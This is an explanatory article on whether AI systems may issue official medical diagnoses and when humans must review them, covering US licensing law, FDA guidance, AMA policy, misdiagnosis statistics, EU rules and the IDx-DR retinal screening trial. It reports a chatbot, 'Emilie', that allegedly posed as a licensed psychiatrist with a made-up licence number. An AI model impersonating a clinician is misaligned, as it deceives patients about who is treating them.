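# Should AI Be Allowed to Give Official Medical Diagnoses, and When Must a Human Review Them?

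## What makes a diagnosis official, and where a human can review it

A medical diagnosis is a judgement about which disease or condition explains a person's symptoms and test results. Until recently, only people made diagnoses. Software that finds signs of disease in medical images came next, followed by large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. LLMs are artificial intelligence (AI) models trained on text, and they can hold a conversation and reason about a case. They now pass medical licensing exams, and a few AI systems have permission to diagnose or prescribe without a doctor approving each case. Doctors, legislators and companies disagree about whether more systems should get that permission, and about which decisions a human should have to check.

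A diagnosis is official when it takes effect in the record, treatment, prescription or payment without anyone else having to make it again. For example, when a doctor enters "type 2 diabetes" in a patient's record, the patient can be prescribed metformin, an insurer has a reason to pay for it, and the next doctor starts from that entry instead of from the symptoms. A neighbour's guess of diabetes is not official, even if it is right, because no pharmacist will act on it.

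American states reserve diagnosis for licensed people. *N.Y. Education Law Section 6521* defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease, injury or other physical condition, and Section 6522 bars anyone without a licence or other authorisation from practising. California defines diagnosis very broadly. Its *Business and Professions Code section 2038*, as the legal website Public.Law reproduces it, covers "any undertaking by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever", paid or free, to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. This includes taking someone's blood pressure, or using a machine to reach a conclusion about their health and telling them the result. Under section 2052 of the same code, diagnosing without a certificate is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

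The usual justification for licensing diagnosticians is that patients cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one until it is too late. The state therefore requires training and exams before it grants a licence, and can revoke the licence afterwards. A California Attorney General opinion quotes the courts' rule, based on a 1916 case, that only "proficient persons, authorized by the state" may diagnose.

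Software holds no licence that a board could revoke, and section 2052 punishes a "person", so in practice a case must be brought against the company or professional behind the system. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed one in May 2026 against Character Technologies, whose chatbot "Emilie" had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, given a made-up licence number and offered assessments. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first action in which a state medical board alleges that a chatbot practised medicine. Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that its disclaimers make this clear.

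### Information, suggestion and decision

People arguing about "AI diagnosis" often don't distinguish between giving a person health information, suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor, and issuing a diagnosis that takes effect. The same software can do all three.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has had pain on urinating for two days, and an LLM given her description writes, "This is most likely a simple bladder infection, and a short course of antibiotics usually clears it." If she reads this on her phone at home, it is information. Nothing enters her record, and she still has to find someone who can prescribe an antibiotic. If a doctor reads it before her appointment, it is a suggestion. The doctor asks about fever, back pain and pregnancy, and then makes the diagnosis. If a telehealth company lets the model act, the sentence goes into her record, a prescription goes to the pharmacy and a bill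 goes to her insurer before any clinician has looked. The sentence is equally likely to be wrong in each case. But if she really has a kidney infection, she has to notice it herself at home, the doctor has to notice it in the clinic, and it may go unnoticed at the telehealth company.

The legal line between information and diagnosis is less clear than this example suggests. A web page about bladder infections is clearly information, but a chatbot that questions the woman and then tells her what she has comes close to California's definition of a diagnosis, even with a disclaimer underneath. Holland & Knight draws the practical line according to what a tool does, and says that scheduling tools and neutral education carry a different risk from tools that ask about symptoms, interpret the answers and give a conclusion about that patient.

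### Image classifiers and language models

These systems are of two kinds, which fail in different ways. A narrow image classifier takes one type of input, such as a photograph of the retina, and can return only a few fixed answers, such as "signs of diabetic eye disease" or "no signs". An LLM takes whatever the patient or doctor types and can return almost anything, though typically it returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. It may also have to choose which questions to ask.

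A classifier is much easier to measure, because two numbers describe most of its performance. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. If a classifier with 90% for both tests 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have the eye disease, it flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also clears 810 of the 900 people without the disease and wrongly flags 90, so only half of the 180 people flagged have it. If just 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same classifier would flag 9 of them along with 99 people without it, and a positive result would be right about one time in twelve. How far to trust a result therefore depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, as well as on the classifier. Developers can also trade sensitivity against specificity. A lower threshold for flagging catches more disease but raises more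 false alarms.

An LLM has no single sensitivity and specificity, because both vary with the condition and with how the patient describes the problem. A regulator has to define the system's scope, meaning the conditions, patients and actions it is for, before judging how well it diagnoses.

### Where a human can stand

Once an AI system produces a diagnosis, a clinician can check it at several points, or not at all. The table lists these arrangements from strictest to loosest.

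| Arrangement | What the clinician looks at | What the clinician can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per-case review | Every case, before the decision takes effect | Stop a mistake before it reaches the patient |
| Retrospective review | Cases whose decisions have already taken effect | Call the patient back, cancel or change the treatment |
| Sampled audit | A fixed share of past cases | Estimate the error rate and correct the system |
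| Escalation only | Cases the AI hands over as uncertain, serious or outside its scope | Decide those cases |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |

Per-case review, with a human "in the loop", requires a person to approve each output. A looser arrangement has a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on flagged cases. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare that person to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a pupil turns up at the office. Escalation works only if the AI can detect when a case is beyond its ability, and they judge current systems to be much worse at this than at exams.

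A sampled audit protects future patients more than present ones. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 1% wrong. A 10% audit would cover 1,000 cases and include about 10 of the 100 mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate at between about 0.5% and 1.8%, but the audit would miss roughly 90 patients with a wrong diagnosis. If just one of the 10,000 cases were catastrophic, the audit would have a 90% chance of missing it. A program can also move from one arrangement to another, as in Utah's trials, where doctors check every case at first and a sample later.

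The American billing system has its own vocabulary for much of this. The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' association, maintains the codes through which clinicians and hospitals charge for services, known as Current Procedural Terminology or CPT. Without a code, as the National Law Review explains, payers cannot recognise a service for reimbursement. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026, sorts AI services into three classes by what the software produces:

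- Assistive software supplies relevant data without a score or a conclusion, and a clinician must interpret the output and report on it.
- Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score or an estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries, which normally feeds into a clinician's own assessment.
- Autonomous software generates the interpretation itself, with no clinician involved at that moment.

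With assistive and augmentative software, the clinician still makes the diagnosis rather than only reviewing it. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, which is per-case review. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless a clinician stops it within a window, for instance after an alert. This falls between per-case and retrospective review, because not objecting counts as consent. At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and a clinician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions, as in a retrospective review or an audit. No class corresponds to escalation alone or to having no human involved. The revision tightened Level III. The earlier text, in AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), left it to the doctor to contest the machine and did not mention a duty to review.

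A human may still approve a case billed as "autonomous." The appendix's standard example of an autonomous service is retinal imaging, which the National Law Review lists at Level I. No clinician has to reinterpret the photograph, but one still decides whether to act on the result. A billing code is also separate from federal clearance, and a tool can have either without the other. The number of codes shows how fast this part of medicine is growing. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 accepted AI codes, up from one in 2021.

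### Who regulates the product and who regulates the practitioner

In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses disease, while the states license the people who practise medicine. FDA clearance does not license anyone to practise medicine, and federal device law still applies when a state waives its licensing rules for a trial. An AI system that issues official diagnoses has to satisfy both federal and state rules, and the state rules differ. California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom has signed, bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions, according to Holland & Knight.

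On the federal side there is one large exemption. In 2016 Congress took some "clinical decision support" software out of the device category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, sets out how the agency reads the law. The guidance is not binding. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions together:

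- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results, records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health care professional, a term that covers nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors, provided that a state or similar body has licensed, registered or certified them.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

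The 2026 text is also lenient about software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA still considers a single specific diagnosis to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA slides, uses paired examples to show the limits of this leniency. A program that gives a doctor a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can be used without FDA device oversight, even if it narrows the list to one condition because the alternatives are highly improbable. If it establishes a definitive diagnosis from a scan, it is a device under FDA oversight. A program that predicts future heart trouble can also be used without that oversight, unless it predicts trouble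 within the next 24 hours.

The 24-hour example shows that the exemption depends on whether a professional can check the software's recommendation. If the professional can see the reasons for it and has time to consider them, the safeguard is a person the state has already licensed. Otherwise, the safety of the decision depends on the product, which then needs its own evidence. FDA therefore asks developers to describe the method, the data and the validation studies in plain language and to point out missing inputs. It also excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because it holds that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

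FDA policy can treat a narrow tool more strictly than a broad one. A retinal classifier whose performance can be measured with two numbers counts as a device because it analyses an image, while an LLM that suggests diagnoses across all of medicine may need no FDA review if it only advises professionals. Goodman and Morgan expect many generative tools to reach clinics without the FDA sign-off they would probably have needed under the old policy.

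An AI system that diagnoses patients directly gets no such exemption, because the FDA treats software that advises patients as a device. It is less clear whether the agency will enforce this. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, argued in the Los Angeles Times that such systems presumably fall under full FDA oversight but that the government has not yet taken a position, which in practice leaves the most autonomous tools the least regulated.

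### How often doctors misdiagnose

When an exemption relies on a professional's judgement, it matters how often professionals are wrong. The best current summary, *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* by the Johns Hopkins neurologist David Newman-Toker (2025), puts American diagnostic error rates at 7.2% for hospital inpatients, 5.2% in emergency departments and 6.3% in primary care. If specialists err about as often as primary care doctors, that comes to about 75 million errors a year. Newman-Toker separately estimates, from how common dangerous diseases are and how often doctors miss them, that about 909,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis (plausible range 684,000 to 1.17 million).

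The inpatient figure comes from a study by Dalal and colleagues on the general medicine service of one large academic hospital in Boston. Two reviewers went through the charts of 675 of 9,147 cases, weighted towards patients with signs of trouble, and a panel of five other clinicians settled the borderline cases. The figure counts only harmful errors, so the rate of all errors must be higher. A newer Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), is based on the charts of ordinary medical inpatients at five hospitals, who were not selected for high risk. It found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%, and harm in 43 of them. In about three quarters of the 52 cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had been slow to do so.

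These numbers are uncertain. Chart reviewers can find only what someone wrote down. Newman-Toker cites work at two hospitals where researchers who followed up with emergency patients by phone found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as chart review had. In cancer studies, the error rate can range from under 10% to over 50%, depending on how long a delay must be to count as an error. Most studies also omit or badly undercount diagnoses of diseases that patients do not have. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that a widely quoted federal report extrapolated its figure of 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency patients a year from four small studies outside the United States.

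Experts reviewing the same chart also disagree about what counts as an error. In the Swiss study, both reviewers independently found an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed about 48 others, and 32 of those were counted as errors after discussion with senior colleagues. The same kind of disagreement affects any check of an AI system's diagnoses against a doctor's opinion.

A reasonable estimate is that doctors make a diagnostic error in roughly 5% to 10% of visits, and reviewers who look closely find a higher rate among hospital inpatients. These figures average easy and difficult cases. According to Newman-Toker, emergency doctors misdiagnose a stroke about 14 times as often when the patient has dizziness as when the patient has weakness. An AI system's score on a set of difficult cases therefore cannot be compared with doctors' error rate of about 6% across all their patients.

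## The view that a doctor must make every diagnosis

Doctors who want a physician to make every diagnosis think AI can gather information, point out what a doctor has overlooked and suggest what might be wrong, but that a diagnosis should take effect only when a doctor has made it. They do not usually deny that physicians make mistakes. The AMA and the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, are the most prominent American organisations that hold this view.

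In June 2026 the AMA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, adopted several policies on AI. According to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, the AMA believes AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". One resolution tells the AMA's leaders to press for laws requiring AI tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician", as *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports. The American College of Physicians (ACP) holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, quotes this position and disagrees with it. The essay is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, the investor Vinod Khosla and others, and several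 of the arguments below respond to it. On October 1 the ACP, the AMA and four other doctors' organisations issued a joint statement, published by the ACP as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for AI because it stresses the assisting role.

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution drafted for the AMA's private practice section, reprints older AMA policy that is more exact. Decisions that AI influences must have set points at which a "qualified human" intervenes, and the physician should step in earlier when a mistake could do more harm. The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Under that definition, a radiologist can supervise software that reads scans, but a family doctor who could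 not read the scans unaided cannot. Taken literally, this would rule out one of the main uses of diagnostic AI, bringing a specialist's skill to clinics that have no specialist.

In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on what physicians should remain responsible for as technology takes over individual tasks. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five responsibilities:

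- keeping patients' trust, and making decisions that fit their goals and circumstances
- using clinical judgement to weigh evidence and competing risks
- shaping new models of care, and defining which tasks must stay with physicians
- introducing AI safely, effectively and fairly
- looking after the profession and preparing the next generation of doctors

The framework's stated objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Making every diagnosis is not on the list, although clinical judgement could include it. The list also includes defining which tasks belong to physicians, and physicians have an obvious financial interest in that question. Some of their opponents have a financial interest too. Vinod Khosla, who founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures, and Neal Khosla, who runs the online care company Curai Health, both co-wrote the JAMA essay.

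### Context that never reaches the record

One argument for having a doctor make the diagnosis is that it depends on things nobody writes down. Willie Underwood, the AMA's president, made this point in November 2026, when the association launched a campaign urging patients to check online health advice with their doctors. ConsumerAffairs' *AMA wants patients to think twice before following online health advice* quotes him as saying that such advice "doesn't know your health history and it doesn't know you".

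In *Dr AI will see you now*, the anaesthesiologist Ronald Dworkin (2025) describes seeing a surgeon kiss a nurse near the hospital car park. Later that week, he was in theatre with the surgeon and a different nurse, whom he had thought the surgeon was dating. Nobody spoke, and when the surgeon asked for sutures, the nurse glared at him and tore the packet open. The patient's safety depended on the two working together, but their quarrel would not have appeared in any hospital record. A similar case in diagnosis might be a woman who says she fell down the stairs while her husband answers every question for her. A doctor in the room can notice this and ask him to step outside. An LLM given only "fell down stairs, pain in left wrist" has no information to suggest another cause.

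Missing context can also lead to false alarms. *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* (Hiltzik, 2026) describes a newspaper columnist who gave ChatGPT ten years of his Apple Watch data. The chatbot's warning about his heart was so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who reviewed the data, called the warning baseless. This is one case involving a consumer product from early 2026, so it cannot show how often current systems make such mistakes. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the Utah Medical Licensing Board raised a related concern in April 2026. The board recommended suspending a trial of AI prescription renewals on the grounds that renewals require clinical reassessment.

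The context argument is partly about what information is available and only partly about who should use it. A nurse can listen to a patient's chest and type in what she hears, and a hospital can give an AI system the full record. Like an AI system, a doctor on a video call cannot press on a patient's abdomen, and an emergency doctor may be meeting the patient for the first time. Underwood's claim that your doctor knows you therefore holds mainly for people with a regular doctor. But someone still has to notice that a fact is missing before they can supply it, and a person in the room has more chances to notice than a system that depends on what others type.

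Context also seems to matter more for treatment than for diagnosis. A doctor and medical educator writing in NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* accepts that AI is approaching doctors' diagnostic accuracy and sometimes exceeds it. The doctor imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer and identical biopsy results. Each can have surgery or radiation now, and risk incontinence and sexual side effects, or wait. The right choice depends on the man, which is a good reason for a doctor to discuss the options with each of them. But both men already have the correct diagnosis, and the example works the same way whether a person or a machine made it. Diagnosis and treatment are harder to separate for simple conditions. The treatment for an uncomplicated bladder infection follows almost automatically from the diagnosis, so whoever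 makes the diagnosis in effect chooses the treatment too.

Some doctors go further and argue that no amount of information would be enough. *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (Blaze Media, 2026), by an internist with nearly 30 years in practice, uses the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's distinction between technical knowledge, which can be put in a book, and practical knowledge, which comes only from experience. The internist thinks good diagnosis needs both. This is a fair objection to diagnosis by flowchart, but it is less clear that it applies to LLMs, which learn from huge numbers of written cases, including odd ones. Researchers can test whether LLMs have picked up something that works like practical knowledge by having doctors and AI systems diagnose the same unusual patients.

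### Someone to question and discipline

A patient whose doctor gets a diagnosis wrong can ask the doctor to explain it, complain to the licensing board or sue. The doctor knows this while making the decision. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on the Becker's Hospital Review website, argues that medical AI should therefore be judged by whether people can hold it accountable as they can a physician, rather than by its performance, since a high exam score doesn't make it accountable.

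In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that accountability normally falls on the person who decides, so a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI system's output is responsible for it. If nobody reviews the output, they argue, responsibility becomes unclear and the patient has no recourse. They describe software in Tanzania that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can run without a trained reader on site. By their account, patients are not told that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a person to check it. If the software misses a case, someone with active tuberculosis goes home untreated and may infect others.

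Tanzanian clinics use the software because radiologists are scarce, so requiring a doctor to make each diagnosis would probably leave many X-rays unread or read late. Brown and Yamoah want patients to know that an AI system is involved and to receive an explanation they can follow, and they want a human to be able to override the result, but they do not ask for a doctor to make each diagnosis.

Someone can also be held responsible without a doctor making the diagnosis. Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance, and in November 2026 the AMA's delegates voted that vendors should pay when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. But compensation does not give the patient a person to question, and a company with millions of users has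 less at stake in one lawsuit than a doctor whose licence is at risk. Leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, have said that physicians should remain accountable for how they use AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). In October the federation convened a group to draft recommendations on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision.

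This accountability is useful only if the doctor can judge the case. A doctor who signs 300 AI diagnoses a day, with a minute or two for each, may be answerable for all of them without having examined any. Holland & Knight warn companies that human review may offer little protection if it is nominal, comes too late or cannot change the recommendation.

### The doorman comparison

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in an August 2026 post called "Straw Men and Doormen" that doctors, like doormen, do things nobody notices until they are gone. The comparison is known from the advertising executive Rory Sutherland's "doorman fallacy". In his example, a hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, replaces him with an automatic one to save his wages, and then finds that he was also hailing taxis, recognising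 regular guests and keeping troublemakers out.

Applied to medicine, the argument is that defining a doctor's job as producing diagnoses leaves out other work doctors do. Suppose a mother brings in a toddler with an ear infection. The doctor diagnoses it in a minute, then notices that the child is behind on vaccinations, that the mother seems exhausted, and that she did not fill the last prescription because of its price. A study comparing AI and doctors on ear infections would measure only the diagnosis.

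The comparison is a good reason to distrust studies that measure only diagnostic accuracy. Sumant Ranji, another physician at the same university, gives a similar warning in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, based on medicine's long experience of trying to improve its quality. He points to a standard scheme for assessing care that looks separately at structure (staff and equipment), process (whether clinicians did the right things) and outcome (what happened to the patient). A correct diagnosis is part of process, and it benefits patients only if it leads to a better outcome.

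Even if doctors do useful work that goes unnoticed, it does not follow that a doctor must make every diagnosis. A hotel can install an automatic door and keep the doorman, and a clinic could let an AI system diagnose an ear infection while a nurse talks to the patient's mother. The JAMA essay's claim is limited to five cognitive tasks, which *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) lists as gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Emanuel also argues that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). Someone still has to find out which of doctors' unnoticed tasks matter and who could do them.

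Some of those tasks may not need a human. KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), which introduces an interview with Wachter, attributes to him the view that AI is the first technology to replicate what doctors thought only they could do. Its examples include showing empathy as well as diagnosing complex cases. A clinic could test the doorman argument by running an AI service for some patients and counting missed vaccinations, unfilled prescriptions and unreported abuse along with wrong diagnoses.

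### How the law enacts the view

In 2026 many states added AI rules to their medical licensing laws. By one count that KFF reports, legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures, and human oversight in health care was among the most common subjects. The strictest rules concern mental health. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Holland & Knight, and Illinois and Nevada adopted restrictions in 2025. These laws generally require a licensed human to provide therapy, however well a chatbot performs.

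California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals. California's AB 1979 is closer to the AMA's position, because it also requires licensed providers to exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that only a licensed professional may lawfully give, even if users are told they are talking to a machine.

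The Pennsylvania medical board's complaint over the chatbot "Emilie" is mainly about impersonation, and it also alleges that the chatbot claimed to have trained at Imperial College London. Holland & Knight note that in many states, using a protected title or claiming to be authorised to practise may be enough to break the law. The board could therefore win without showing that any of Emilie's assessments were wrong, and a win would not settle whether an accurate system that openly identifies itself as AI may diagnose.

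The rules on online medical care that China's National Health Commission issued in 2022 come closest to writing the strict view into law. They forbid AI software to impersonate or replace the doctor, require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally, and ban prescriptions that AI generates automatically. They do not ban software that advises the doctor.

The European Union relies on oversight instead. Its AI Act imposes the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes most clinical AI, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

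- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 then requires hospitals and other users to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article requires a doctor to sign each diagnosis. Article 14 requires case-by-case confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A clinician who monitors a diagnostic system and can step in might therefore satisfy Article 14 without approving every case. The oversight must still match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so an authority could demand closer review for a system that diagnoses heart attacks than for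 one that grades acne. Each country's rules on who may practise medicine also apply. The 2026 amendments to the Act moved the start of both articles' duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A diagnosis that starts or withholds treatment would almost certainly qualify. The exceptions for decisions that use health data require either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, together with safeguards. Under Article 22, a European telehealth company could let an LLM diagnose a woman's bladder infection and send the prescription if she had explicitly agreed, but she would have the right to give her side, contest the decision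 and have a person step in. The article does not require that person to be a doctor, or require anyone to look at the case before the prescription goes out.

Adding a nominal human step does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score automatically was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI diagnosis that a doctor approves without reviewing may still count as an automated decision.

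### In principle or only for now

Some people who hold this view would reject AI diagnosis no matter how good it became, while others base their objection on today's evidence. Dworkin is in the first group. His article's subtitle describes judgement as something AI medicine "will never have", an objection that no trial result could change. *Beyond the Exam* also sets limits that apply "regardless of demonstrated AI capability", but only for certain kinds of decision.

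Topol calls himself an AI optimist but objects that "we're not there yet". He wants much tighter testing before companies offer these products to patients. Doctors who opposed Iowa's HSB 766 in 2026 also cited the technology's newness. The bill would have licensed providers of AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, wanted a trained human as a safety check, "especially as these models are brand new". The objection that the models are new will weaken with time, but Tibben also argued that existing licensing boards already adapt their rules as medicine changes.

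The AMA's position combines the two, being categorical about titles and licences but more flexible about supervision. Its November 2026 release "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor" distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The title of another AMA article that month, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, ends with the answer "Not AI". The AMA's policy on supervision calls for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions", but that human need only be capable of intervening, which someone monitoring the system from a distance could do. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today". Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework, released in October, would let AI gain clinical authority through evidence. The ACP's quoted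 wording, by contrast, has no exceptions and no condition under which AI's role could grow.

In his reply to the JAMA essay, Whyte also said he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. If an AI diagnosis counts as a test, the AMA could allow AI to make it and still insist that only doctors practise medicine. However, New York's definition of practising medicine begins with "diagnosing".

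Wachter does not rule out AI-only care either. According to the JAMA essay, he expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Prasad, a physician who described his colleagues' anger at the essay, goes further and thinks it "absolutely possible" that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors.

Anyone who objects only to the present evidence should say what evidence would be enough. The Blaze Media internist asks for randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials at several hospitals, measuring hard clinical results. Part of that standard does not apply, because a diagnosis has no placebo, and doctors' own diagnoses never had to pass such a trial. But researchers could randomly assign patients to a doctor or an AI system and compare deaths, complications and missed disease. There is no agreement on what result would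 be good enough. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95% accuracy would be enough for software that detects sepsis, or 80%, or 70%, and told Tanner, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

Those who object in principle do not need a threshold, but they may find it harder to justify the effect on patients. If an AI system working alone came to miss half as many strokes as doctors do, keeping the diagnosis with doctors would leave some people avoidably disabled. Dworkin would then have to show that relying on human judgement justifies this harm, or that it prevents a greater one that the stroke figures do not measure.

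## The view that AI may diagnose alone in narrow, tested tasks

American regulators have already decided how accurate an AI system must be to diagnose one disease without a doctor. In April 2018 the FDA announced that it had authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician having to interpret them. People who want more such authorisations think an AI system should be allowed to diagnose alone once researchers have tested it for one condition, in one kind of patient and in one setting. They would leave everything outside those limits to clinicians.

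The clearest advocate of this view is Michael Abràmoff, a retina specialist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa. He founded the company now called Digital Diagnostics, which sells IDx-DR under the new name LumineticsCore, so he has a financial interest in the view. In an interview on the company's website, he said that assistive AI did little about high costs, uneven quality and poor access to care. Assistive AI can make a specialist faster, but the patient still has to get to the specialist. Abràmoff told McKeough, in *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care*, that he wants to reach everyone who needs care, including people who never visit his clinic. The AMA published that admiring profile despite its policy that AI should only assist.

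### How the diabetic eye exam works

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, and treatment works best early, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams. About half of patients with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to an FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

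The AI exam takes place in an ordinary primary care office. A member of staff photographs each eye twice, and one part of the software checks within seconds whether the pictures are sharp, well exposed and correctly aimed. If they are not, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts gives the patient drops to widen the pupils. A second part of the software then searches the pictures for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a further algorithm combines the findings into one result. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the wording of the two disease results, and there is a third for unusable pictures:

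- more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional
- negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy: rescreen in 12 months
- insufficient image quality

The third result, inconclusive, means the software doesn't have to call a patient positive or negative when the pictures are too poor. In the trial that led to its authorisation, 33 patients never got good enough pictures, and 10 of them had the disease. If the software had called all 33 negative, those 10 would have waited a year for their next screening, and its sensitivity would have fallen from 87% to 83%. A clinic also needs a plan for these patients. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Johns Hopkins Medicine refers patients with an inconclusive result to a specialist, just as it does those with a positive one.

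### What the trial found

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

Each patient then had a second, much more thorough examination. Expert photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measures swelling. Three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote. The software was therefore judged partly on disease that its own pictures could not show, which is one reason its sensitivity was lower than the 97% that an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset.

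Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software caught 173 of them. The trial's official estimates were 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, against goals of 85% and 82.5% discussed with the FDA beforehand. The sensitivity result is less decisive than it looks because its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below the 85% goal, and the statistical test only had to rule out a figure of 75% or lower. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to both the software and the results until the data were final.

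Suppose 1,000 patients take this exam and 200 of them have the disease. At the trial's accuracy, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Referred to an eye specialist | Told to return in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 174 | 26 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 74 | 726 | 800 |

About 70% of the people referred would have the disease. The 74 needless referrals would take time and cause worry, but a specialist examines each patient before any treatment. The software would miss 26 people with the disease, about one in 29 of those with a negative result, and nobody would examine them.

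Missing 26 people would be hard to defend if all 1,000 would otherwise see a good eye doctor. But if only half of them would, a doctor who never made a mistake would find 100 of the 200 cases, while the software would find 174. Eye doctors also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye with a lens and a light caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard.

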